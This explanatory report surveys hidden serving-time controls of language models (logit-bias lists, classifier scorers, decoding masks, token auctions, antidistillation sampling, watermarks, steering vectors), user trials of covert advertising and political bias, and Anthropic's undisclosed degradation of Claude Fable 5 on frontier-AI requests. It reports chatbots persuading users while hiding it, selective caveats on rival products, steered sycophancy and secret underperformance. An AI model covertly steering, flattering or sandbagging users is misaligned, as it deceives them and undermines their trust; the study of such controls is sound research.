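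$$\hat Z(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{y_k = y\}\; e^{r_k/\tau}}{\pi_0(y_k)}$$

Here $y_k$ is the token at position $k$, $\pi_0(y_k)$ is the probability the model gave it, $r_k$ is the reward for the whole answer, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the reward counts. When the aim was accuracy, the researchers chose a reward that made $e^{r_k/\tau}$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

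Dividing by $\pi_0$ corrects for how common a token is. For example, if the model gives "so" a probability of 50% and "hence" a probability of 10% at each of 100 positions, "so" might appear 50 times, 30 of them in correct answers, and "hence" 10 times, 8 of them in correct answers. "So" has the higher raw count, but after the division the values are 0.6 for "so" and 0.8 for "hence", the fraction of each word's appearances that were in correct answers. The bias is the logarithm of this value, apart from a small constant that prevents extreme biases for rare tokens and a shift that centres the biases on zero. "Hence" therefore receives a bias about 0.29 higher than "so", which raises its probability relative to "so" by a third.

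Cohen and colleagues call the method black-box because it needs no weights or gradients. The formula divides by log probabilities, so an outsider would still need a service that returns them, but the company that runs the model always has them.

Accuracy rose modestly, from 30.3% to 33.1% on MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 test problems, and from 22.2% to 28.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. The MATH gain is more than sampling error would explain, but the GPQA test had only 45 questions, so its gain amounts to 13 correct answers instead of 10. Fine-tuning the same model, which trained about ten million parameters, worked better. Cohen and colleagues also trained lists to shorten answers, keeping only settings that preserved accuracy on a validation set. Llama's answers to MATH problems shrank from an average of 941 tokens to 864 and those of Google's Gemma from 316 to 299, while Qwen3-4B's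 barely changed. Fine-tuning cut Llama's average to 466.

Of the 5,739 tokens that appeared in test answers, the accuracy list made 137 more likely and 5,602 less likely. Two of the tokens it boosted most end the answer. The tokens it suppressed most include "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson", which the model tended to produce when it had finished a solution and began imitating a mathematics website. The list improved the score by helping the model stop in time and keep to the format, without adding mathematical skill. The brevity list strongly suppressed "Check", and Cohen and colleagues warn that it can shorten answers by removing useful verification. A customer would see a quicker reply with no sign that a check had been removed.

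The paper derives a hard limit on what a fixed list can do. The ideal correction at each step depends on the prompt and everything written so far. A single list can reproduce it only if each token's correction is the same in every context, apart from a constant added to all tokens, which cancels out. Suppose the provider wants "reliable" to gain one point over "expensive" when the sentence is about product A, and to lose one point to it when the sentence is about product B. No list can do this, because the difference between the two biases would have to be both +1 and −1.

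Cohen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for cases in which a list fits the ideal correction approximately. If $V$ is the average variance of the reward between repeated answers to the same prompt, $R$ the range of the reward, $T$ the length of the answer in tokens and $\varepsilon$ the largest mismatch between the list and the ideal correction, then

$$\text{gain} \;\ge\; \frac{V}{R}\left(1 - e^{-R/\tau}\right) - R\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{T}{8}}$$

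For a reward of 0 or 1, $V$ can be at most 0.25. With answers of 1,024 tokens, the square root is about 11.3, so the guarantee gives no useful bound unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.022. Longer answers require a smaller $\varepsilon$. A list can do well without the guarantee, as the MATH result shows. But the formula explains why the method suits habits such as stopping and formatting, where the same correction helps almost everywhere.

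This limit makes a fixed list a poor way to give a model a hidden loyalty. A list that made product A's name more likely in a recommendation would also make it more likely in an account of programs that lost their customers' data. A provider could use a trigger to switch lists, but the bias would then vary with the request and not with the sentence. The list would also be fairly easy to inspect, because each entry belongs to one token and a large bias on a brand name would stand out. Not every entry has a meaning, however. The token that the brevity list promoted most was "Personal", which Cohen and colleagues attributed to an accident of the training data.

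### Scores that depend on the text so far

A simple step towards using context is to bias only words that already fit. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) built a table of token scores by counting words in labelled texts. A token scores highly for "elementary reading level", for example, if it is much more frequent in elementary texts than in harder ones, and the score shrinks if the token is too rare for a reliable count. At each step, their program takes the model's most probable candidates, finds the few with the highest scores and adds a constant to their logits. A word that makes no sense at that point is not a candidate, so its logit is not raised, which avoids the trouble OpenAI had with "microwave" in its recipes.

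The method needs no training. In a test with three reading levels, GPT-4o judged that 84.5% of the texts from Llama 3.1 8B matched the intended level, against 37.1% when the researchers put the request in the prompt. For politeness, the figures were 77.2% and 56.7%. Reading-level accuracy peaked at a bias of 1.5, which multiplies the odds of the favoured group by about 4.5. The comparison favours the method, because An and colleagues used versions of Llama that Meta had not trained to follow instructions. Commercial assistants follow instructions much better, so prompting would work better on them. Steering for politeness also produced less fluent text than prompting did, as measured by how well a language model could predict it.

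Older methods use additional models to judge the candidate words. Two from 2021, DExperts and FUDGE, became standard points of comparison. DExperts runs an "expert" model and an "anti-expert" model beside the main one and adds the difference between their logits to the main model's. FUDGE uses a classifier that reads the unfinished text and predicts whether the completed text will have a desired quality. In tests by An and colleagues, DExperts did slightly worse than prompting on reading level (35.1%) and better on politeness (68.8%). It was about as accurate as their own method at producing toxic or non-toxic text on demand (76.9% against 78.3%).

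All these methods fit Camargo's formula $z' = z + \lambda s$. Once the logits have become probabilities, it reads:

$$P'(w) \propto P(w)\, e^{\lambda s(w)}$$

The $\propto$ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. In FUDGE, $s$ is the logarithm of the classifier's prediction, so when $\lambda = 1$, FUDGE multiplies the model's probability for each word by the classifier's estimated probability that the word will lead to the wanted result.

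Unlike the fixed list, such a scorer can rate the same word differently depending on the context. Suppose a provider has trained a classifier to predict whether a finished comparison will favour product A. After the assistant has written "A is", the classifier rates "reliable" at 0.9 as the next word, "adequate" at 0.5 and "expensive" at 0.2. After "B is", it rates "reliable" at 0.2 and "expensive" at 0.9, while "adequate" stays at 0.5. For simplicity, the model's own probabilities for the three words are the same in both sentences.

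| Next word | Model's own probability | Altered, after "A is" | Altered, after "B is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| reliable | 30% | 50.9% | 11.3% |
| adequate | 40% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| expensive | 30% | 11.3% | 50.9% |

At $\lambda = 2$, "reliable" would follow "A is" 68.5% of the time. The unmodified model might have written any of the six sentences. In Camargo's political example, an assistant asked about regulation can emphasise either consumer protection and stability or compliance costs and lost flexibility. A scorer could favour either vocabulary without introducing a false statement.

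This method needs extra computation because a scorer must rate the candidates at every step. A classifier is also harder to inspect than a list of biases, because its scoring criteria are spread over its weights and an inspector would have to test it on many texts. However, the published experiments concern reading level, politeness and toxicity, which classifiers recognise fairly well from individual words. None tested whether a scorer can make a long product comparison favour one company and still read as a fair assessment. The example above is a calculation, and Camargo's paper contains no experiments.

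### Grammars, lists and masks

Constrained decoding replaces the score with a rule about which tokens are legal. Before each token, a checking program compares the text so far with a grammar or a list and marks every token that could continue it correctly. The sampler drops the others and rescales the rest:

$$P'(w) = \frac{m(w)\,P(w)}{\sum_v m(v)\,P(v)}$$

The mask $m(w)$ is 1 for a legal token and 0 for an illegal one. It works like a bias of minus infinity on every illegal token.

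A purchasing agent might use a language model to choose a supplier and a second program to place the order. The second program expects a record with one field, the supplier's name, which must be Acme, Brandt, Northfield or Northgate. A grammar restricts the model's output to this format. It allows only one continuation at each point until the supplier's name begins, where the model has a real choice. Someone could delete Northgate from the list of legal names.

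| Supplier | Unmodified | Northgate masked, each name one token | Northgate masked, "North" a separate token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Northfield | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Acme | 20% | 33.3% | 20% |
| Brandt | 10% | 16.7% | 10% |

If each name is a single token, masking Northgate divides its share among the other names in proportion to their existing shares. If the model instead writes "North" first and then "gate" or "field", the checker must allow "North", because a legal name begins that way, and the model chooses it 70% of the time. Only "field" is legal after that, so Northfield gets all of Northgate's share. Which competitor gains from a mask can thus depend on how the software splits the names into tokens.

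The buyer receives a complete, correctly formatted record with no sign that an option was removed. If the agent explains its reasons in free text before it fills in the record, it may argue for Northgate and then order from Northfield, which would be a clue. Repeated trials would also expose the mask. A model that chose Northgate 40% of the time without the mask would fail to choose it in 20 independent attempts only about once in 27,000 such series. But a buyer who places one order sees only one choice, and the agent may have had good reasons for it.

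Widely used services already document a control, logit bias, that can act as a mask. OpenAI's lowest setting, −100, multiplies a token's odds by about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, which in practice forbids it. Cohen and colleagues point to documented logit-bias settings in other hosted services, including Microsoft Azure and Fireworks AI, and in the serving programs vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. They applied their own list through vLLM's logits processor, a function the program calls before it picks each token. An operator can write any rule into such a function, including one that uses a grammar or a list of suppliers.

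These settings let more people install a hidden control. The developer who builds the purchasing agent on a hosted model can send the biases with each request, and the company that runs the model may have no part in the decision. An audit of that company would then find nothing wrong.

### Auctions for tokens

Researchers have worked out more theory for advertising than for any other commercial use. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues proposed an auction that runs at every token. Each advertiser supplies a single bid and a language model that writes the kind of advertisement the advertiser wants. The auctioneer collects every model's next-token probabilities, combines them according to the bids and draws a token from the result.

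The paper examines two ways of combining them. With $b_i$ for advertiser $i$'s bid and $p_i$ for its model's probabilities, the linear rule takes a weighted average of the probabilities, and the log-linear rule takes a weighted average of their logarithms:

$$q(w) = \frac{\sum_i b_i\, p_i(w)}{\sum_i b_i} \qquad\qquad \ln q(w) = C + \frac{\sum_i b_i \ln p_i(w)}{\sum_i b_i}$$

The constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose an airline's model gives "Alpha" 60%, "Hawaii" 39% and "Beta" 1%, and a hotel's model gives the same figures with "Alpha" and "Beta" swapped. With equal bids, the linear rule gives "Alpha" and "Beta" 30.5% each and "Hawaii" 39%. The log-linear rule gives "Hawaii" about 72% and the two brand names 14% each, because it favours words that have a reasonably high probability in both models. For two advertisers, the log-linear rule is a case of the scoring formula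 above. If the first advertiser has a share $\lambda$ of the total bids, then $q \propto p_2\, e^{\lambda \ln(p_1/p_2)}$, so a word's score is the logarithm of its probability in the first advertiser's model divided by its probability in the second's.

The choice of rule affects how the auctioneer can charge bidders. Under the linear rule, a higher bid always moves the output towards what the bidder wants, whatever the others bid. Dütting and colleagues show that this is not true of the log-linear rule. The linear rule's property allows the auctioneer to charge second prices, meaning that a winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

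One demonstration used a custom version of Google's Bard assistant and the invented brands Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort. It ran one model with a different prompt for each advertiser instead of separate models. As the airline's share of the bids fell from 100% to zero, the text moved from the airline alone to a joint advertisement and then to the resort alone. Some sentences made offers that were in neither prompt, such as a week's stay for $1,000. When two rival hotels competed under the linear rule at nearly equal bids, the system advertised a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was a bidder. When Gamma's share was 40%, the system went back to advertising the Gamma Hotel, although its rival had bid more. The paper prints only one text for each setting, so it shows that the mixture can produce readable advertisements but not how reliably the bids control them.

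*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) identifies a flaw in selling influence word by word. An advertiser might pay to steer a reply into recommending cheap flights to Hawaii "via", then lose the bid for the next token, where her brand name would have gone. The paper instead proposes having each advertiser place a value on whole replies and aiming for the reply with the highest total value.

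In the commercial systems that companies have described publicly, advertisers buy space beside the answer. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed official documentation as of May 2026 and found no publicly documented production system that auctions insertions into the generated text. OpenAI places labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers for eligible users of its free and cheaper plans, and states that they do not influence the answers. Microsoft puts advertisements below Copilot's response. Google can show them above, below and, in some markets, within the AI summaries in its search results, using its existing advertising auctions. Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude free of advertising and of paid influence on its answers. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they do not establish how the serving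 systems behave.

### Probability placement

Everyone involved in Dütting and colleagues' auction knows that the space is for sale, whereas with Camargo's probability placement, the user takes the answer for the assistant's own judgement. Besides naming the sponsor's product more often, such an assistant could mention a competitor's drawbacks but omit the same drawbacks in the sponsor's product, or keep returning to one company however the user rephrases the question.

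Money need not change hands. Qiu and Mei's account of commercial influence also covers a platform that favours its own products and outsiders who plant text for the model to read. They measure the influence as the difference between two probabilities:

$$P(x \mid \text{do}(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid \text{do}(\varnothing), u, c)$$

The first term is the probability that the assistant recommends product $x$ to user $u$ in context $c$ with the intervention $\pi$, and the second is the same probability without it. By this measure, the bias of 0.5 in the accounting example had an influence of about twelve points. Someone with access to the serving stack can measure both terms by switching the intervention off, but a user or an ordinary auditor observes only the first.

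All the components of probability placement already exist. Text watermarks, for example, adjust token probabilities in a hidden pattern so that generated text can be recognised. But Camargo gives only illustrative figures for a sponsored assistant and no evidence that one exists. Qiu and Mei describe the evidence for influence subtler than a product mention as fragmentary demonstrations.

A provider could run the missing experiment cheaply, but it would be hard for anyone else. It would take a current assistant, a scorer trained to favour one real company, and a few thousand ordinary customer questions. Without it, nobody outside the industry can say how strongly a provider could bias an assistant before its advice became noticeably worse.

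### Answers designed to be bad lessons

Researchers have taken antidistillation sampling further than probability placement by building it and testing it in the laboratory. Distillation, which trains a student model on the answers of a teacher model, lets a competitor copy much of a reasoning model's ability at a fraction of the original cost. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changed the teacher's choice of words so that its written reasoning would still lead to correct answers but make poor training material.

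Their score estimates how much harm each candidate word would do to a student that learned from it. The real student is unknown, so they use a small stand-in called the proxy. Let $\ell$ be the proxy's error on a benchmark and $\theta$ its weights. A training step on the word $w$ moves the weights in the direction $\nabla \ln p(w)$, and to a first approximation the error changes in proportion to

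$$\langle \nabla \ell,\; \nabla \ln p(w) \rangle$$

Calculating this directly would require a separate gradient for every word in the vocabulary at every step. But the same expression is also the rate at which $\ln p(w)$ changes when the weights move in the direction $\nabla \ell$, the one that makes the proxy worse at the benchmark. Savani and colleagues therefore compute $\nabla \ell$ once, save a second copy of the proxy moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, and compare the two copies' predictions:

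$$\Delta(w) = \frac{\ln p(w;\, \theta + \epsilon \nabla \ell) - \ln p(w;\, \theta)}{\epsilon}$$

A word gets a positive score $\Delta(w)$ if the worsened copy gives it a higher probability than the original copy does. The sampler then uses $P'(w) \propto P(w)^{1/\tau} e^{\lambda \Delta(w)}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. This is the same structure as DExperts, except that the expert is a deliberately damaged model. Each word requires two extra predictions by the small proxy.

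In the tests, the teacher had 7 billion parameters, and the proxy and the student were 3-billion-parameter models from different families, Qwen and Llama. The students learned from the teacher's solutions to mathematics problems. For comparison, Savani and colleagues also degraded the teacher's text by raising the temperature. The teacher's accuracy had to fall to 20% this way before the students did worse than they would have without distillation, whereas antidistillation sampling had the same effect with the teacher at 70%. The strength $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between protecting the teacher's skill from being copied and preserving its accuracy. Savani and colleagues present antidistillation sampling as a proof of concept.

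Later work has been less encouraging. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that further training largely removed the damage to the student when the defense was applied at low to mild strength. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that testing the teacher's accuracy is not enough, because its reasoning must also stay fluent and usable for the reader.

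Antidistillation sampling serves a purpose of the provider's that is unrelated to the user's question, but it is not a hidden loyalty in the usual sense because it favours no outside party. Unless a trigger limits it to suspected copiers, a student who asks for help with algebra receives reasoning whose wording the provider has optimised to be poor training data for other models. The experiments measured the effect only on other models, so it is not known whether such text also teaches people badly.

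Secrecy has become a design goal. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) aims to reduce the chance of discovery by altering only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so that the whole remains coherent. The commercial motive behind this research also affects what outsiders can check. Savani and colleagues observe that the threat of distillation gives companies a reason to withhold token probabilities and to show users a summary of the reasoning. Token probabilities are among the best evidence an auditor could have of a bias in the logits, but a company might withhold them solely to deter copying.

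## Trials with people using altered models

Most users see the text of an answer but not its token probabilities. Several research groups have tested what these users notice. Two groups altered the model at serving time, one by changing a chatbot's sampler and the other by using a steering vector. The other studies put the influence in a hidden prompt, so their results apply to steering and logit changes only by analogy.

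### A watermark in Gemini's answers

The largest test was of SynthID-Text, a text watermark that Google developed for its Gemini chatbot. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The watermark is a hidden pattern in the wording that anyone with the right key can check for. Adding it changes only the sampler, not the model's weights.

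For each new token, the software combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to produce a random seed. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a series of scores, each 0 or 1. The sampler then runs a knockout tournament. In a three-round tournament, it draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so the same token can appear more than once, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first score advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The second and third scores decide the later rounds, and the winner becomes the next token.

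A single round with two candidates shows what this does to the probabilities. Let $P(w)$ be the model's probability for token $w$, $g(w)$ its score, and $G$ the total probability of all tokens that scored 1. Adding up the ways in which $w$ can win gives

$$P'(w) = P(w)\,\bigl(1 + g(w) - G\bigr)$$

In the accounting example, A and B each had a 45% probability and everything else shared the remaining 10%. If A scores 1 and the rest score 0, $G$ is 0.45, and A's probability rises to 69.8% while B's falls to 24.8%. This is a larger shift than the bias of +0.5 produced. But the scores are random, and B is just as likely to score 1. Averaged over all possible scores, A's probability is still exactly 45%. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortion and show that it holds when every match has two candidates. Matches with more candidates leave a stronger watermark but distort the probabilities.

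Anyone with the key can recompute the scores of the words in a text and average them:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $m$ the number of rounds (usually 30 in the experiments), and $g_\ell(x_t)$ the score of token $x_t$ in round $\ell$. The average score is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for watermarked text. The watermark is weak where the model is almost certain of the next token, because nearly all the candidates are then the same.

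Google tested the watermark on live traffic by sending a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. It then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Rating is optional, so the comparison covers only answers that users chose to rate. In a smaller controlled test, raters saw answers to 3,000 questions from Google's open model Gemma 7B, with the watermarked and unwatermarked versions side by side. They showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Google then put the watermark into regular use in Gemini.

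The live test of Google's watermark is good evidence that a company can change how a popular chatbot chooses its words without its users minding. But Google designed the watermark to preserve quality, and it doesn't promote any opinion. With a given key, the same four words always favour the same next words, but the key assigns those preferences without regard to meaning, and they change with the wording. The test is therefore evidence only about changes whose effects cancel out. A bias towards product A would accumulate from answer to answer. It might not show up in the ratings either, because a customer who buys A on the chatbot's advice may be satisfied with the answer.

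### Four weeks with a steered chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how people respond to a chatbot that tries to befriend them. They gave a large number of people a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B steered at layer 31 with a vector for "relationship-seeking", which covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user.

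The researchers learned the vector by optimisation instead of subtracting average activations. They collected about 16,000 examples, each containing a warm and a cold reply to the same conversation. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. A single number, the dose, then set the chatbot's manner, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (very warm).

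A preliminary study with 297 people tested whether users could perceive the dose of steering. Participants rated conversations at different doses on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend. They also ranked four replies, each generated at a different dose. Ratings of relationship-seeking rose linearly with the dose, while ratings of coherence showed no significant trend. People can therefore perceive this kind of steering when they can compare several versions.

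In their main trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of a chatbot, with doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half of the participants discussed personal and emotional matters, and the other half discussed UK policy. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

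The table shows how the warm versions (doses above zero) differed from the cold ones (doses below zero) in the four-week trial. All figures are points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
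| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, even as participants grew sadder about parting from them. A month of warm conversation did not measurably improve emotional or social health. Most of the effects peaked at a dose of 0.5, and the warmest version was less popular. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their steered model at a dose of 0.28, so a company would have to add only a little warmth to reach the level that produced the most attachment.

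Participants clearly responded to the dose, but none of the paper's outcomes measures whether they suspected that someone had set it. One result suggests that they would have misread the cause, attributing a difference in the chatbot's manner to a feature it did not have. Among the half of participants whose chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them.

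Asking the chatbot to behave differently would not have removed the steering either. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, for example by telling the model to act more like a tool. Models whose manner was set by a prompt shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. The steered model, at the extreme doses of −1.5 and +1.5, shifted by less than 0.25. The researchers valued this stability because it kept participants from undoing the treatment. In a commercial service, a steered trait would likewise persist when users asked for something else, although an assistant that cannot change its tone on request might arouse suspicion.

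The steering had side effects, as in the laboratory studies. The rate of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, so the participants with warm versions probably also got more of them. Scores on most standard tests stayed within 2% to 5% of the unaltered model's at doses between −1 and 1.

The trial is the best available evidence that steering at serving time can change what people feel and intend over weeks. The vector made the chatbot warmer towards the user and favoured no third party, so the trial did not test a hidden loyalty. Kirk and colleagues also ran tasks closer to that concern, in which the chatbot discussed moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, but they reserved those results for a separate paper.

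### Advertising woven into answers

Commercial influence has a clearer beneficiary, and two experiments measured whether people notice it. In both, a prompt told the model what to promote.

For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Their software picked a product to suit the topic and the user's inferred interests, then prompted the model to work it subtly into the reply. The 179 participants believed they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw answers with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner.

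In the groups that received advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant explained, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." The group that received unlabelled advertisements from GPT-4o gave the highest ratings of any group for helpfulness and credibility, though it had only 31 members. In a separate test on 80 standard tasks, an automated judge gave a smaller model lower marks in every category when its answers contained advertisements. The two results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different models and questions, but user ratings are evidently a poor way to detect this kind of alteration.

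The label did little to help. Roughly half the people shown it said they had not noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it. More of them asked the chatbot why it was showing them advertisements or told it to stop.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured people's choices as well as their impressions. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the average share of those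 guesses that were right, with anyone who reported no bias counted as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
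| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The scores were low mostly because people noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of people using the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and only 14.6% of those using the chatbot that hid its aim did. Some people will report bias in any system, so these figures need a baseline. Dividing the scores in the table by the accuracy Salvi and colleagues give for people who reported bias implies that about 12% of search users and 10% of neutral chatbot users also reported it. Hidden persuasion therefore raised the share of people reporting bias by only about five percentage points over the neutral chatbot, while it raised the share of sponsored choices by about 14.

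The models' techniques explain why a single conversation revealed so little. They added caveats and warnings to rival books far more often than to sponsored ones, and wrote 67 more words on average about each sponsored book. The caveats had the strongest statistical link to a sponsored choice. Researchers on covert political bias describe the same selective use of caveats, which a reader could detect only with a second, unbiased description of the same books. The label and the warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

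Participants could also give up their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about five points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot, so the large majority of those who had first kept it did so again. The stakes were low, though, and people may be more careful when they buy insurance or choose a doctor.

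The 61.2% came from a model instructed to sell, so it does not estimate what a logit bias or a steering vector could achieve. The instructed model could plan. It tailored its pitch to the reader's stated tastes, and the concealing version toned its pitch down. A fixed vector cannot adapt this way, and its effects on other subjects might be easier to notice. The scorers described under probability placement could come closer because they react to the text so far, but nobody has tested them on shoppers. The users' failure to notice is the finding most likely to carry over, since it depended on what the answers looked like rather than on how the provider produced them.

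### Politically biased assistants

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, ran a similar experiment on political opinions with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States. They made GPT-3.5 Turbo liberal or conservative by adding hidden text to each message, or left it neutral. The result again applies to steering only by analogy, and the model is now several generations old.

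In one task, participants played a city's mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They then discussed their budget with the chatbot and submitted a final version. Participants from both parties moved towards the chatbot's politics. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The conversations averaged only about five messages.

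In a second task, participants learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Biased chatbots again moved opinions in several comparisons, including some where the chatbot opposed the participant's party. But on topics that liberals usually support, the neutral chatbot shifted members of both parties to the left, and the liberal version had no additional effect. A service with no deliberate bias is therefore not necessarily a neutral baseline.

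People recognised this bias more often than they recognised the advertising. When asked afterwards, 54% of those who used a biased chatbot said it was likely or definitely biased. But their opinions and budgets moved about as much as those of people who had not recognised it. Fisher and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to detect a difference. They also could not randomly assign people to notice the bias, so those who noticed may have differed in other ways. People who claimed above-average knowledge of AI were somewhat less affected, though the evidence was weak.

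The biased versions used the same rhetorical techniques as the neutral one, but the conservative version emphasised security and the liberal one fairness. A steering vector for a political outlook could plausibly produce the same pattern, since Tam's experiment with congressional tweets changed the framing of answers in a similar way.

### Comparing answers between users

In all these trials, the researchers could see every version of the chatbot, but participants usually saw only one. The exception was the preliminary study by Kirk and colleagues, in which some people saw the versions side by side and others saw them one at a time. Qiu and Mei point out that without seeing the other versions, even a user who recognises a promoted product cannot discount its influence.

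Three newer studies examine what one person can notice alone, in conditions closer to those that users of a hidden control would face. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), the same people talk to a chatbot that secretly receives their heart rate and pupil size and to one that does not, then repeat both conversations after learning about the sensing. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants describe in their own words what the assistant was trying to achieve before the researchers reveal its hidden incentive. *AI Watchdog* (2026) includes ten scripted manipulative turns in a 28-turn conversation and measures separately whether people flag them and whether they comply.

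None of the trials let users who had received different treatment compare their answers. This matters because a provider could bias the assistant for only some customers. Friends or colleagues who ask the same question are the people most likely to notice, but chance variation would make it hard for them. In the accounting example, two people with unaltered assistants would get different recommendations about 58% of the time, counting all the minor products as one. The figure would still be about 58% if one of the assistants were biased by +0.5 towards A. About 250 affected and 250 unaffected people would have to pool their answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual standard of significance. They would also have to know who belonged in which group, and that might depend on something none of them would think to compare, such as the billing country on their accounts.

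## The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the general public. When a request appeared to concern frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced language models, Anthropic's software was designed to make the model less useful without telling the customer. Anthropic disclosed this in a technical document published the same day, and it gave up the secrecy within two days, after researchers protested. The aim was to withhold help rather than to nudge a buyer towards a particular product, but the design had the two parts of a hidden control, a classifier as the trigger and a change to the running model as the response.

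### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic released the same model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Fable 5 went to everyone else with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested them, the two share the same underlying weights, so the difference between them lay in the serving stack. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3% to Mythos 5's 88% because a safeguard passed about a fifth of Fable's attempts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

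Classifiers decided which requests to treat differently. According to Anthropic, the cybersecurity safeguard first runs a probe on the model's activations for all traffic. Anything the probe marks as suspicious goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic tested Fable's cyber safeguards on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models attack known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. A commercial trigger can thus be very reliable on clear cases but still need a long exchange before it activates, so someone who tests a service with single questions may never see it act.

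Anthropic documents the classifier for frontier development less thoroughly. It says the classifier targets work on pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many computers, and the design of machine learning chips. It does not give a detection rate or explain how the classifier works.

### What the original card announced

Anthropic has since replaced the original passage, but several writers had copied it. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert reprints its opening paragraphs in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on Interconnects. Two other posts quote the sentences about methods and scale: *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, and *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, by Willison (2026). The copies match where they overlap.

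Fable 5 had visible safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to distil the model. Requests that triggered them went to Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for frontier development "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but the safeguards would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)".

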